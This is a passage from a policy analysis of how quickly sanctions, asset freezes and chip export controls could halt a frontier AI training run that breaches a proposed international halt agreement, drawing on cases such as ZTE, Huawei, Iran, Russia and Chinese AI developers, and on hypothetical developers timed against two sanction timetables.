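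This forecast comes from an anonymous source, and Moonshot might want Washington to think the rule is hurting it, or customers to expect less of its next model. But a developer that rents its chips would be expected to face this kind of problem. This is also the clearest case among these companies of an outside measure threatening to slow training itself within months.

The rule gives data centre operators already providing this service 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, and the Commerce Department will consider each request separately. A 133-day run that began on the day the rule took effect would be about two thirds complete by the deadline, and one that began before 7 October would be finished. A developer partway through a run could use the 90 days to finish it, or at least to save its checkpoints and look for chips elsewhere. Moonshot is already trying to rent more computing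 power in Europe, according to The Business Times.

An asset freeze on Moonshot might work faster than the export control has. Renting computing power abroad requires a willing supplier and a cross-border payment, so a financial sanction could interrupt it by deterring the supplier or blocking the payment.

### Whether money or chips are scarcer

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese business publication 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. His hedge fund, High-Flyer, was funding DeepSeek at the time. Other developers have less patient backers, but some recent evidence supports his claim.

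In the Indonesian deal, for example, $150 million would rent H100s for 75 million hours at $2 an hour, enough for about 10^26 FLOP. That is nearly 16 times what Zhipu used for GLM-5, although Moonshot would presumably have needed some of the capacity for other work. Moonshot had agreed to spend the money, but by the time it dropped the deal, the rule had made the chips much harder to get.

Alibaba has far more money than Moonshot and also relies heavily on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips, according to Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge. Bloomberg's *US blacklists Alibaba-owned company in setback to AI ambitions* reports that Alibaba now hopes better chips of its own design will make up for the restrictions. Alibaba's position suggests that money alone does not solve the problem.

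Zhipu is also limited by its finances. The $560 million from its share sale would rent nearly enough H100 time to repeat Grok 3's training, but Zhipu lost about 2.4 billion yuan, or more than $300 million, in the first half of 2025, so it needed much of the money to keep operating. Anthropic spends as much on computing in about five days as Zhipu raised in the sale. Even if the United States lifted every export control, Zhipu would still need much richer backers to compete at that scale.

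Whether chips or money is scarcer therefore depends on the developer and the size of the run. Chips seem to be the limit for Alibaba, and were for DeepSeek when Liang spoke. Zhipu could run short of either. It is probably the easiest of the three to hurt with financial sanctions, because it loses money and has to keep raising more. But much of its funding has come from Chinese investors, including local governments, whom an American investment ban wouldn't bind. Zhipu would run out of money only if they stopped funding it too.

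Chinese chips are beginning to fill the gap. Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors, though it is unclear how many Huawei can make. Triolo says China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough computing capacity for training. He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs with performance close to that of leading Western developers.

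### The case that the controls worked

None of these measures is known to have stopped a training run at Zhipu or DeepSeek. But the chip controls may have had a more limited purpose, to keep Chinese developers from training at the scale of their American rivals, and they have probably had some success at that. Zhipu's GLM-5 used a small fraction of Grok 3's computation, and Moonshot reportedly has no domestic replacement for its foreign chips. Chan expects the performance gap with leading American models to widen in the near term.

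It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the controls, because American companies have also raised far more money and the best of them had a head start. China's commerce ministry says that Chinese models have come out at around the same time as leading American ones and lead the world in certain fields. The ministry has a reason to play down the effect of American measures, but Chinese developers have produced strong models with much less computing power than the American leaders use.

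The sceptics' best argument is that the move to domestic hardware could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Chan thinks it could, and that developers who have already adapted will have a head start. The November rule would have little effect on a developer that trains entirely on Chinese chips in a Chinese data centre. If that developer also pays its bills in yuan, a freeze would disrupt little of its work.

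The chip controls would help a halt coalition mainly before any breach. Since 2022 they have limited how many advanced chips Chinese developers could buy legally, so a Chinese developer that broke a halt agreement in 2027 would probably start with a smaller cluster than it would have had without them. Its training run would take longer or produce a weaker model, giving the coalition more time to respond. Another Entity List announcement on the day the run began would add little.

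## Where proposed halt agreements place sanctions, and how they try to save time

The United States took months or years to decide on most of its measures against Chinese AI developers, but it was under no deadline. Two proposed halt agreements are designed to speed up such decisions. In one, the United States and China lead the coalition, and members work to deadlines of hours and days. In the other, a group of smaller countries agrees on the penalties before anyone breaks the rules. Both make sanctions an early response to a breach and allow force in extreme cases.

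The first proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is a full draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt superintelligence development until someone can build it safely. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. It also prohibits anyone from keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s outside a monitored site.

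A developer with 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would pass the upper limit about seven hours into a run. A run the size of Grok 3's would take 133 days on that hardware, so almost all of it would remain. Because the upper limit is so low, the coalition would have a clear breach to act on very early, provided someone notices.

### Sanctions before force

Article XII of the draft applies to members and outsiders alike. If a member has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, or is about to, it may take what Scher and colleagues call protective actions. These include hacking the project, seizing its chips and disabling its hardware by military means. A member should do this only as a last resort, and normally only after trying milder measures such as:

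- trade restrictions or economic sanctions
- asset restrictions, which would presumably include a freeze
- visa bans
- an appeal to the UN Security Council

Members could impose the first three measures on the same day. If they instead tried the measures one at a time and gave each a month to work, they would use up about 120 of the run's 133 days.

The draft also makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A training run that could end within months might well count as time-sensitive from its first day. Article XII doesn't settle this, so a government in a hurry could skip sanctions altogether, and a cautious one could still be waiting for them to work when the model was finished.

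Scher and colleagues want force to remain available because they think a country that wrongly sees superintelligence as beneficial might not be deterred otherwise. The threat of force could also make sanctions work faster. A developer with enough money for a year might ignore an asset freeze on its own but stop if it expected an air strike within a month. The freeze would then seem to have worked quickly, although the developer had stopped because it feared the strike. Iran may have kept its stock of uranium enriched to 20% small for a similar reason.

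Article XII lets a single member take a protective action without waiting for a vote. The Executive Council, which governs the agreement, reviews the action afterwards, and the other members promise not to retaliate if it was justified. This saves time but makes a mistaken or self-serving attack more likely. The acting member must also state publicly what would make it stop, a kind of clarity Drezner found missing from the sanctions on Russia. However, this duty applies only to protective actions, not to the sanctions that come before them.

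### Deadlines that don't bind outsiders

If one member suspects another of cheating, the suspected country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Executive Council calls for an inspection, the country must open the site within 24 hours. If the inspectors then needed a week, the Council could have its evidence about two weeks after the first complaint.

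But the Council can only call for sanctions, which each government would have to impose under its own laws. It also needs consensus to order an inspection, so either of its first two members, the United States and China, could block one to protect a friendly country.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book, gives the Council 15 members and lets a majority order an inspection. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto. This would make it harder for one country to block a decision, although persuading 15 governments might take longer than persuading two.

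These deadlines don't bind non-members, which never agreed to admit inspectors. To detect a training run in a non-member country, the coalition would depend on satellites, intelligence agencies and people inside the project. Scher and colleagues propose that members offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. This could save more time than any inspection deadline, because an engineer knows when a run begins, whereas a satellite shows only that a building is drawing power. The draft encourages members to watch non-members but doesn't require it.

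Article VIII could put financial pressure on non-members immediately. It forbids members to fund, host or supply tools for prohibited AI research, and MIRI explains that this applies to their people and firms wherever they are. It would work like a permanent investment ban, because an investor would break it with the first payment, even if no government had put the developer on a sanctions list.

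### Fewer chips instead of faster sanctions

Scher and colleagues rely more on controlling chips than on punishing people who use them. MIRI argues that many of the problems non-members could cause would disappear if they lacked the hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and three companies dominate the market for the fast memory they need. If the United States, China and their close allies all joined, MIRI thinks it would be virtually impossible for any other country to produce the best AI chips.

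Such controls lengthen the training run, though they don't make sanctions work any faster. With 10,000 H100s instead of 100,000, a run the size of Grok 3's would take about 3.6 years. Since two thirds of successful sanctions reach their goal within three years, sanctions would have a reasonable chance of working before the run ended.

Chip controls have much less effect on the chips a country already has. MIRI expects non-members' stocks to shrink as chips wear out and become obsolete, but if 10% failed each year, half would still work after six and a half years. MIRI therefore considers it vital that every country with a large stock joins. It thinks incentives, or sanctions if necessary, could bring most of them in because they depend enough on trade with the United States or China.

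MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can deal with a country that breaks a norm against dangerous technology, but neither case is encouraging about sanctions. North Korea developed nuclear weapons despite them, and MIRI emphasises sabotage when discussing Iran's programme.

Members that leave the coalition may also take large clusters with them. The sister draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before leaving and to hand over or disable its larger clusters during that time. If the country complied, the coalition would have a year's warning before any training could legally start.

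Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends requiring only four months' notice of withdrawal. Finke imagines a non-member that has bought enough chips to catch up and is starting to build its data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so members that could leave within that time could resume training before the non-member overtook them. Shorter notice protects members against a non-member but gives them less warning of each other's withdrawal. Four months is also slightly shorter than a 133-day training run.

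Finke mentions a scheme that would avoid slow sanctions by having members hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, which they could shut down by withholding the keys. This could stop a training run immediately, but a non-member would be unlikely to hand over its keys. Finke assumes that no such scheme exists, in which case the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

### Penalties agreed in advance

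The proposal for a coalition of middle powers doesn't assume that the United States or China will join at first. Its members would stop selling AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. They would also agree on a series of red lines for AI research and the penalty for crossing each one. The penalties would rise from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation.

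Fixing the penalties in advance removes much of the bargaining, because governments would only have to agree on whether a developer had crossed a line. That could still take a long time. Britain, France and Germany, for example, waited six years to use snapback against Iran. A numerical limit on training would leave less to argue about than a red line such as "automating AI research", which a developer could approach gradually.

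Members would also impose each penalty together, which would spread any retaliation across the group. Fear of retaliation held the United States back over DeepSeek, and a middle power would have even more reason to hesitate. Acting together also leaves the target fewer places to buy what it has lost.

Escalating penalties have a serious weakness when time is short. If the heaviest penalty applies only after the most dangerous research, the model may be nearly finished by then. The lighter penalties also give the target warning, as Huawei's first listing did. A coalition could address both problems by imposing a complete freeze after the first forbidden training run, but countries would probably be slower to agree to that.

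The table compares the two proposals using the five stages of delay.

| Stage | US–China draft | Middle-power proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Faster in member states only | Depends on a separate verification scheme |
| Political decision | Faster, with deadlines for members and freedom to act alone | Much faster if members agree that the target crossed a line |
| Legal implementation | No wait for the ban on funding research; unchanged for a freeze | Faster only if members pass the laws beforehand |
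| Economic effect | Stronger, because both superpowers take part | Stronger than if members acted separately |
| Programme effect | Unchanged unless members use force | Unchanged unless members use force |

Neither proposal would make a developer with its own chips and a year's funding run out of money sooner. At most, either could eliminate the delay before a sanction takes effect, which was long for DeepSeek and Iran but only days for Russia's central bank.

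### What a fifth of the world economy could do

The middle-power agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. This threshold is meant to produce a group that could form without a superpower but still put real pressure on one. Until then, countries could show they were willing to take part without taking on the agreement's burdens or provoking anyone.

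Suppose a superpower produces 25% of the world's GDP, and its foreign trade is worth 30% of its own GDP. If a coalition with 20% of world GDP had a share of that trade proportional to its GDP, the trade between them would be worth 8% of the superpower's GDP. That is just short of 10%, the level at which sanctions succeed half the time in van Bergeijk's figures. So the coalition would have a fair chance of eventually winning some concession, but a much smaller chance of winning one within the time a training run takes.

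The same trade would be worth 10% of the coalition's GDP, so a complete embargo would hurt its members slightly more than the target. They would need to be very worried about superintelligence to keep the embargo up for long. If a second superpower of the same size joined, the coalition's trade with the target would rise to 18% of the target's GDP. The proposal has the best chance of working if each new member encourages others to join, until the last superpower outside faces near-total isolation.

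A small coalition could restrict the supply of chips more than its share of trade suggests. If it included the Netherlands and South Korea, it could withhold the machines and much of the memory needed to make new AI chips. That would mainly hurt later training runs.

The coalition would have less financial power than its size suggests. Banks in Turkey, China and the Emirates dropped Russian customers because they feared losing access to dollars, which only the United States can threaten to cut off. If the United States were the target, the coalition could freeze an American developer's assets in member countries and ban investors in those countries from funding it, but the developer could still use American banks, investors and cloud providers. A small coalition would have better chances against a developer in a country that needs the coalition's banks or data centres.

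The proposal's supporters think trade and diplomatic pressure may be enough if countries join early, but they accept that it could come too late. Once a superpower believes that superintelligence is close and will bring total victory, it may accept enormous temporary costs, and even complete economic isolation could fail to stop it. Yet many governments probably won't worry enough to join until superintelligence looks close.

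### Stockpiling before a ban

Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might buy up computing power beforehand so they can keep using it unmonitored afterwards. They may also refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres. Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to cooperate, but not if those states hold large numbers of untracked chips.

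Both proposals would give a lot of warning. Scher and colleagues plan to introduce their agreement in stages, and the middle-power agreement would collect signatures until it reached its threshold. The sister draft would give members 120 days after the treaty entered into force to find their clusters and move them to declared sites. If a member secretly began a 133-day run on the first day, the run would be about 90% complete by the deadline.

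A hidden stockpile could also become more useful over time. The 3.6-year run on 10,000 H100s is of little use to anyone who needs a model soon. But if algorithms improved threefold a year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about five months. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The halt would slow algorithmic progress by restricting research, but an outsider to the agreement could continue its own research.

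Barnett recommends that governments start looking for chip stockpiles now and require new chips to report their location in order to work. He also suggests selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and offering them cloud access instead. This would make later sanctions much faster, because more developers would rent their chips. It would work less well against a large state, which is more likely to insist on owning its hardware.

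Barnett also argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI companies would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules abroad. This is plausible for leaders who fear extinction, but the delay over DeepSeek suggests it is less so for those with milder worries.

### A response window that shrinks

A pause can become harder to defend even if nobody cheats at first. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models two rivals that have agreed to stop advancing, one of them six months ahead of the other. Gan asks how long the follower would need to reach the leader's frozen level if it secretly restarted, and how much monitoring would deter it. The model doesn't include sanctions, because a country that discovers cheating responds by restarting its own development.

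The follower catches up through its own research and through diffusion, meaning ideas that spread from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. If the follower's own research continued at a constant speed, the catch-up time in months would be

ln(1 + r) / d

Here d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and r is the progress from diffusion divided by the progress from the follower's own research when it restarts. In Gan's example, d is 0.106 and r starts at about 4.3, which gives 16 months.

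During the pause, both sides keep installing chips. The gap between their models stays the same, but the follower's research capacity doubles every year. After 24 months, its own research would be four times as fast, r would be about 1.1, and catching up would take 7 months. In Gan's full calculation, the follower's research also keeps speeding up while it catches up, so the times fall from 12 months to 5.74 months.

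The agreement holds only if inspectors are likely enough to catch a cheating country in time. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for ending up in an open race. A country caught in time gets 1.0 instead of 3.2, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32%.

Monitoring costs money, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. In the example, this pays for inspections that would catch a cheat once every 18 months on average. At that rate, they need 6.89 months to have a 32% chance of catching one. Applying the same rate to Gan's catch-up times gives these chances:

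| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Chance of detection in time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 49% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 43% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 38% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 33% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 27% |

The chance falls below 32% just before month 19. After that, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating would cost more than the countries gain from the agreement.

The dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs without evidence and took the six-month lead and the initial catch-up time from another group's scenario. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the agreement going until about month 32, while doubling it would make agreement impossible from the start. The model also assumes that passing the frozen leader gives a follower a decisive win, though in Gan's example the leader would still develop the most advanced AI first if it restarted at the scheduled end of the pause. The basic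 mechanism still seems sound, because any rule that freezes models but lets chips accumulate makes later cheating faster.

A slow response shortens the period of cooperation further. Gan finds that if restarting takes two months, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9. If the coalition relied instead on sanctions that took four months to stop the follower, cooperation would last only until about month 4. With a delay of more than 5.1 months, it would never hold. Iran's nuclear expansion stopped 20 months after the Swift ban, so sanctions that slow could not sustain cooperation in this example.

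The coalition still has good reason to want a response other than restarting. In Gan's more pessimistic scenario, a race that began at the start of the pause would have an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would be better off letting the follower cheat, so its threat to restart wouldn't be believable. Sanctions don't require the coalition to race, so threatening them is more believable, even if they are less likely to work in time.

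Scher and colleagues would let existing chips keep running under inspection. They acknowledge the worry that this makes breakout time too short, since a country that decided to break the agreement would already have its hardware. If countries instead dismantled their AI chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, compared with the one-year breakout time under the 2015 Iran nuclear agreement. Scher and colleagues nevertheless want to keep the benefits of today's AI, and they think strong verification and political will would be enough to stop a rogue state. Their proposal therefore depends heavily on political will, which they agree doesn't yet exist.

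### Whether late penalties still deter

Sanctions too slow to stop a training run might still persuade a country not to start one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that every country would do better to cooperate, perhaps with carefully designed deterrence, than to race to build AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the usual case for racing with a table of payoffs. Each country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races, so racing is the better choice whatever the other country does. If the numbers were real amounts, a penalty of more than 1 would make it better to hold back when the other country did, and a penalty of more than 2 would make it better even when the other country raced. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, but in this example a coalition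 needs lighter sanctions to keep a country from racing first than to stop it once its rival has started.

How fast the penalty must arrive depends on what the winner gets. If the first country to build such AI could dominate all the others, it could force them to lift their sanctions, so only costs imposed before it finished would matter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the winner would dominate completely. If they are right, it would still need to trade and borrow, and sanctions could cost it a great deal for years. A country that expected this would have a reason not to start, even if it knew the sanctions couldn't stop the training run.

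## The delays side by side, and three hypothetical developers timed

The table below times each measure from the event that prompted it. For ZTE, that event was its admission of false statements; for Huawei, its finance chief's arrest and later its first listing; for Iran in 2012, the IAEA's report; and for Russia and Sberbank, the invasion of Ukraine. DeepSeek's wait starts with the American committee's approval, and Zhisuan's with the charges against its founder.

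| Case | Trigger to decision | Decision to economic effect | Decision to programme effect | What ran short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZTE, export ban, 2018 | 40 days | 24 days | 24 days | American parts |
| Huawei, Entity List, 2019 | about 5 months | over 16 months | none on research | little at first |
| Huawei, block on foreign-made chips, 2020 | 12 months | about 7 months | none on research | phone processors |
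| Iran, Swift ban, 2012 | 4 months | within 7 months | 17–20 months | oil income, foreign currency |
| Iran, American withdrawal, 2018 | no clear trigger | within 5 months | none: enrichment grew | oil income, foreign currency |
| Russia, reserve freeze, 2022 | 4 days | 2 weeks, then reversed | none: weapons output rose | foreign reserves |
| Russia, threat to foreign banks, 2023 | 22 months | a few weeks | military imports fell within 5 months; no known fall in weapons output | banks willing to take payments |
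| Sberbank, full freeze, 2022 | 41 days | within the year | no stop; new model in testing after a year | AI chips |
| Zhipu, Entity List, 2025 | unknown | none found | none found in 22 months | AI chips, perhaps money |
| DeepSeek, unpublished listing | at least 327 days | — | — | AI chips |
| Zhisuan, sanctions, 2026 | 31 months | too early to tell | too early to tell | unknown |
| Moonshot, limit on rented chips, 2026 | unknown | about a week | sources expect months of delay | rented chips |

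Only the ban on ZTE, an export control, clearly stopped a target's main activity within 133 days. Of the financial measures, the threat to foreign banks came closest.

The economic effects are hard to compare because some are falls in a currency and others are falls in revenue. A fall in revenue also doesn't always shorten a company's runway. Huawei's profits rose in 2021 even though its revenue fell steeply, according to Capacity Media's *Huawei revenue falls 28.5% in a year as US sanctions continue*. Selling its Honor phone brand probably helped.

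Governments decided quickly when the offence was obvious and they had already prepared the penalty, and slowly when they feared retaliation or waited for a court. Once they had decided, sanctions hurt the programme quickly only if it needed regular deliveries or a continuing service from a supplier that obeyed them. Google, for example, withdrew its Android services from Huawei's phones in the same month as the first listing (Barrett, 2021, *Huawei’s plan to stockpile chips didn’t pay off*, Fortune). The harm came slowly when the programme had large stocks, or when a government protected it while the rest of the economy went short.

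### Two timetables and three developers

The fast timetable combines the quickest steps in the table. The coalition detects the run on day 30 and freezes the developer's money on day 34, after the same 4-day delay as with Russia's reserves. The freeze has an effect on day 58, after the same 24-day delay as with ZTE.

The slow timetable is based on Iran in 2012. Detection takes 90 days, the decision another 120, and the effect on the programme another 610. The freeze therefore starts on day 210 and affects the programme on day 820.

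The detection times are assumptions, and perhaps optimistic ones. At the highest monitoring rate that countries would pay for in Gan's example, inspectors would have about a 5% chance of catching a secret effort within 30 days and a 15% chance within 90. A cluster of 100,000 chips should be easier to find than the effort in that example, because it needs so much power. Both timetables also assume that the sanctions eventually work, though most sanctions don't.

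The three developers differ in who owns the chips and who pays the bills:

- **A** rents 100,000 H100-class chips from a cloud company in a coalition country. It pays about $144 million a month in rent and $20 million in wages, has no other income, and has three months of costs (nearly $500 million) in money that the coalition can't freeze.
- **B** owns 100,000 such chips in a finished data centre. It has local staff, local power and spare parts, and its government will pay the $28 million a month that it costs to run.
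- **C** is a state programme with one million such chips, also installed and powered, and can use all of them for one run.

Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieves 40% of it. The smaller run needs 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3, and the larger one needs 5 × 10^27. The table shows how much of each run is complete when each freeze starts and when it takes effect.

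| Developer and run | Length (days) | Day 34, fast freeze starts | Day 58, fast effect | Day 210, slow freeze starts | Day 820, slow effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, smaller run | 133 | 26% | 44% | finished | finished |
| B, larger run | 1,447 | 2% | 4% | 15% | 57% |
| C, smaller run | 13 | finished | finished | finished | finished |
| C, larger run | 145 | 23% | 40% | finished | finished |

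### Developer A

On the fast timetable, A loses access to its chips on day 34, when the cloud company must stop serving it. A may also lose its work if the only copies of its checkpoints are on the cloud company's machines, because the freeze could prevent the company from handing them over. A checkpoint is small enough to download, so a careful developer would copy each one to its own machines during the run.

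If A rented from a company outside the coalition instead, it could keep training until its money ran out on day 124, nine days before the run was due to finish. It could probably cover those nine days by postponing wages, because the same money would pay the rent alone until about day 137. To stop the run, the coalition would also need to frighten the cloud company, as the United States frightened Chinese banks within weeks.

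On the slow timetable, A finishes 77 days before the freeze starts. Renting makes A easy to stop only if the coalition decides in time.

### Developer B

B loses little on day 34. The fast timetable's 24 days are the time ZTE took to run out of parts, and B has no such shortage. The coalition can stop B only by persuading B's government. ZTE settled 54 days after its ban. If B's government gave in as quickly, training would stop on day 88, with 66% of the smaller run complete. But ZTE had already shut down when it settled, whereas B would still be working and would have to give up its model.

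If the freeze starts on day 34 but B's government takes as long as Iran's to compromise, B could complete four of the smaller runs and most of a fifth before stopping.

The larger run gives the coalition much more time. Even on the slow timetable, sanctions would take effect when the run was 57% complete. But going by the timing in the CEPR column, only about 22% of sanctions succeed within three years. The political pressure may also fade after two years, as it did in Dizaji and van Bergeijk's model of Iran. Two years after a freeze on day 210, B's larger run would still need nearly 17 months.

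B probably wouldn't train for that long, because its run would exceed even the 42.6-month limit that *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* gives when only hardware is improving. B could also add chips partway through. Doubling its cluster after a year would cut the larger run from four years to about two and a half. Restricting B's chip purchases is therefore essential to giving sanctions time to take effect.

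### Developer C

C finishes the smaller run 17 days before detection under the fast timetable. Running a million chips together is difficult, but even at 20% utilisation C would need only 27 days. No sanction that starts after training begins could plausibly stop that run.

The larger run takes 145 days, about as long as B's smaller one. At the earlier assumptions of $70 per megawatt-hour and 150 MW per 100,000 chips, its electricity would cost about $365 million. That would be unlikely to deter a government that had already spent about $30 billion on the chips, at $30,000 each. On the fast timetable, C's leaders would have 111 days to change their minds between the freeze and the end of the run, but on the slow one they would have the model before the coalition agreed to act.

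### Penalties fixed in advance

Fixing the penalty beforehand helps most against A. If the coalition could freeze A's money on the day it detected the run, the freeze in the slow timetable would move from day 210 to day 90, when 68% of the run is complete.

Penalties agreed in advance can still take weeks to apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security spent 40 days giving ZTE notice and a chance to respond before activating its suspended ban on the company. If detection took 90 days and the freeze took another 40, it would reach developer A on day 130, three days before A finished.

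Money deposited in advance would be easier to take. ZTE, for example, risked losing a $400 million deposit and facing a new ban of up to ten years if it breached the terms of its ten-year probation. A coalition could demand similar deposits from developers in member countries, in case they or their governments later left the agreement. These deposits would have to be much larger, since $400 million is less than a seventh of what B's chips would cost at $30,000 each. A developer that had always been outside the coalition would have little reason to pay.

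Advance notice also encourages targets to stockpile, which uses up cash. Huawei's rush to buy chips cut its cash flow by 61.5% in 2020, to $5.4 billion, according to Barrett. A private developer that spent its reserves on chips before a freeze would run out of money sooner afterwards. B and C have governments to replace the money, so stockpiling is nearly always worthwhile for them.

### Sanctions during construction

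The coalition gains far more against B by acting before the data centre is finished. If B builds as fast as xAI did, in 122 days, and the fast timetable starts on the first day of construction, the freeze arrives 88 days before training can begin. B would still be waiting for chips, cooling equipment and network switches, much as ZTE was waiting for parts, so the 24-day effect becomes plausible.

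On the slow timetable, a freeze would come 210 days after construction begins, which is 88 days into the smaller run. If construction took a year, as is more usual, the same freeze would come about five months before training began. C's site would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, and sites of a gigawatt or more take between one and 3.6 years to build, so even a hesitant coalition might have time to stop the last shipments.

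This depends on treating construction as a breach. The 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would make that simple for members. A member would break the limit by taking delivery of a seventeenth unmonitored chip, long before any large training run. The coalition could use the same threshold to decide when to sanction outsiders. But a government that had hidden enough chips beforehand would need foreign suppliers only for the building, if at all.

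### Better algorithms and faster chips

B can also shorten its larger run by waiting until better algorithms let it train an equally capable model with less computation. If algorithms improve by a factor r each year and B waits w years, it needs

1,447 / r^w days

of training. The waiting and training together are shortest when the training lasts 365 / ln(r) days. The results below are rounded to the nearest ten days.

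| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Wait (days) | Training (days) | Total (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| 1.5 times | 430 | 900 | 1,330 |
| 2 times | 530 | 530 | 1,060 |
| 3 times | 490 | 330 | 820 |
| 6 times | 400 | 200 | 600 |
| 60 times | 250 | 90 | 340 |

Epoch AI's central estimate is threefold, with an interval from twofold to sixfold. The highest estimate Barnett cites is sixtyfold. At threefold, B would do no large-scale training for 16 months and then train for 11 months. The coalition would have 330 days from the start of the run to act, instead of four years, and B would be almost two thirds of the way through if the freeze came on day 210.

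Without other laboratories' published research, a rate of 1.5 to 2 times may be more realistic for B, which gives the coalition a training period of 17 months to two and a half years in which to act. That is enough for a fairly slow decision, but not necessarily for one as slow as the Zhisuan decision.

The assumed chip speed could also be too low. Scher and colleagues say that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. At the speed assumed here, 40% of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip, they would take 18 days. Finishing in a week would require running the chips at almost their full peak speed, or using a less precise number format that they handle about twice as fast. At that pace, B would finish the smaller run in about 52 days, and the run would already be 65% complete when the fast freeze started.

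### Experiments before the run

The coalition has more time if the developer still needs to experiment. If the smaller run takes 22.6% of the cluster's time, as MiniMax's spending would suggest, A needs about 455 days of experiments before it can start the run. Even if the coalition took 210 days from the start of the experiments to detect the effort and decide on a freeze, the freeze would cut A off about eight months before the run.

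B's government could keep paying throughout, so the extra time helps only if the coalition uses it to change that government's mind. Including experiments, B's effort would take 588 days, still less than the 820 days in the slow timetable. C could run many experiments at once and might need only a couple of months.

The coalition gets these extra months only if it detects the early experiments, and only if the developer hadn't finished them before the halt.

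### Preventing the next run instead

Supporters of sanctions can accept that B will finish its current model and still make a strong argument that preventing the next, larger one matters more. Frontier developers have depended on rapid growth in training computation, which Epoch AI estimates has risen about fivefold a year for frontier language models since 2020. The larger run here is ten times the size of Grok 4's, and at that rate the frontier would reach that size about 17 months after Grok 4.

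If B can't buy more chips, it needs four years for that run. To finish in 145 days, it must find another 900,000 chips, which would cost about $27 billion at $30,000 each, not counting buildings or power equipment. A purchase that large needs willing suppliers and banks, so sanctions could interrupt it. They also have years to do so, and sanctions that constrain a target have succeeded more often than those meant to change its mind. Sberbank is an encouraging example, though export controls probably caused most of the effect there.

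Gan's model is another reason to think this could work. In the example, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from ideas spreading from the leader. Once the follower passes the leader's frozen model, it has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's full speed at the same level of capability. A developer that had just overtaken a halted leader might therefore advance slowly for a while, especially if sanctions kept its cluster small.

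The reply works much better for B than for C. C already owns the chips for its next run, so sanctions that block new purchases would limit it only in the generation after next. Gan similarly finds that a follower with as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, although it starts just as far behind.

B might also find a supplier at home. Gordon (2024), in *Huawei shrugs off U.S. sanctions to take top place*, cites a Reuters report that demand for Huawei's AI chips was forcing the company to slow phone production, because it made both kinds of processor at one facility and many came out faulty. A government could order the same trade-off on a larger scale, giving up phones to make chips for its next cluster. This would still take years if few of the chips worked.

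B may not need a larger run to make its model more dangerous, either. The draft by Scher and colleagues limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP, because such training can change a model substantially. B's cluster performs that much computation in 42 minutes. B could spend months further training the model it had just finished, without buying anything.

The reply fails completely if the current model is the one the coalition most needed to prevent, and that model might only need to be good at AI research. Barnett points out that such models could bring rapid algorithmic progress without further training. If each copy needed eight chips, B could run 12,500 copies as soon as the smaller run ended, for roughly the same electricity bill. If the copies raised the yearly improvement in algorithms from threefold to sixtyfold, B could match the larger run within 340 days on its existing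 chips, after only 90 days of training.

The coalition probably wouldn't know beforehand whether it faced this case. Letting the first run finish to concentrate on the second is reasonable if B is well behind the frontier, as Sberbank was, but very dangerous if B is close to automating AI research.
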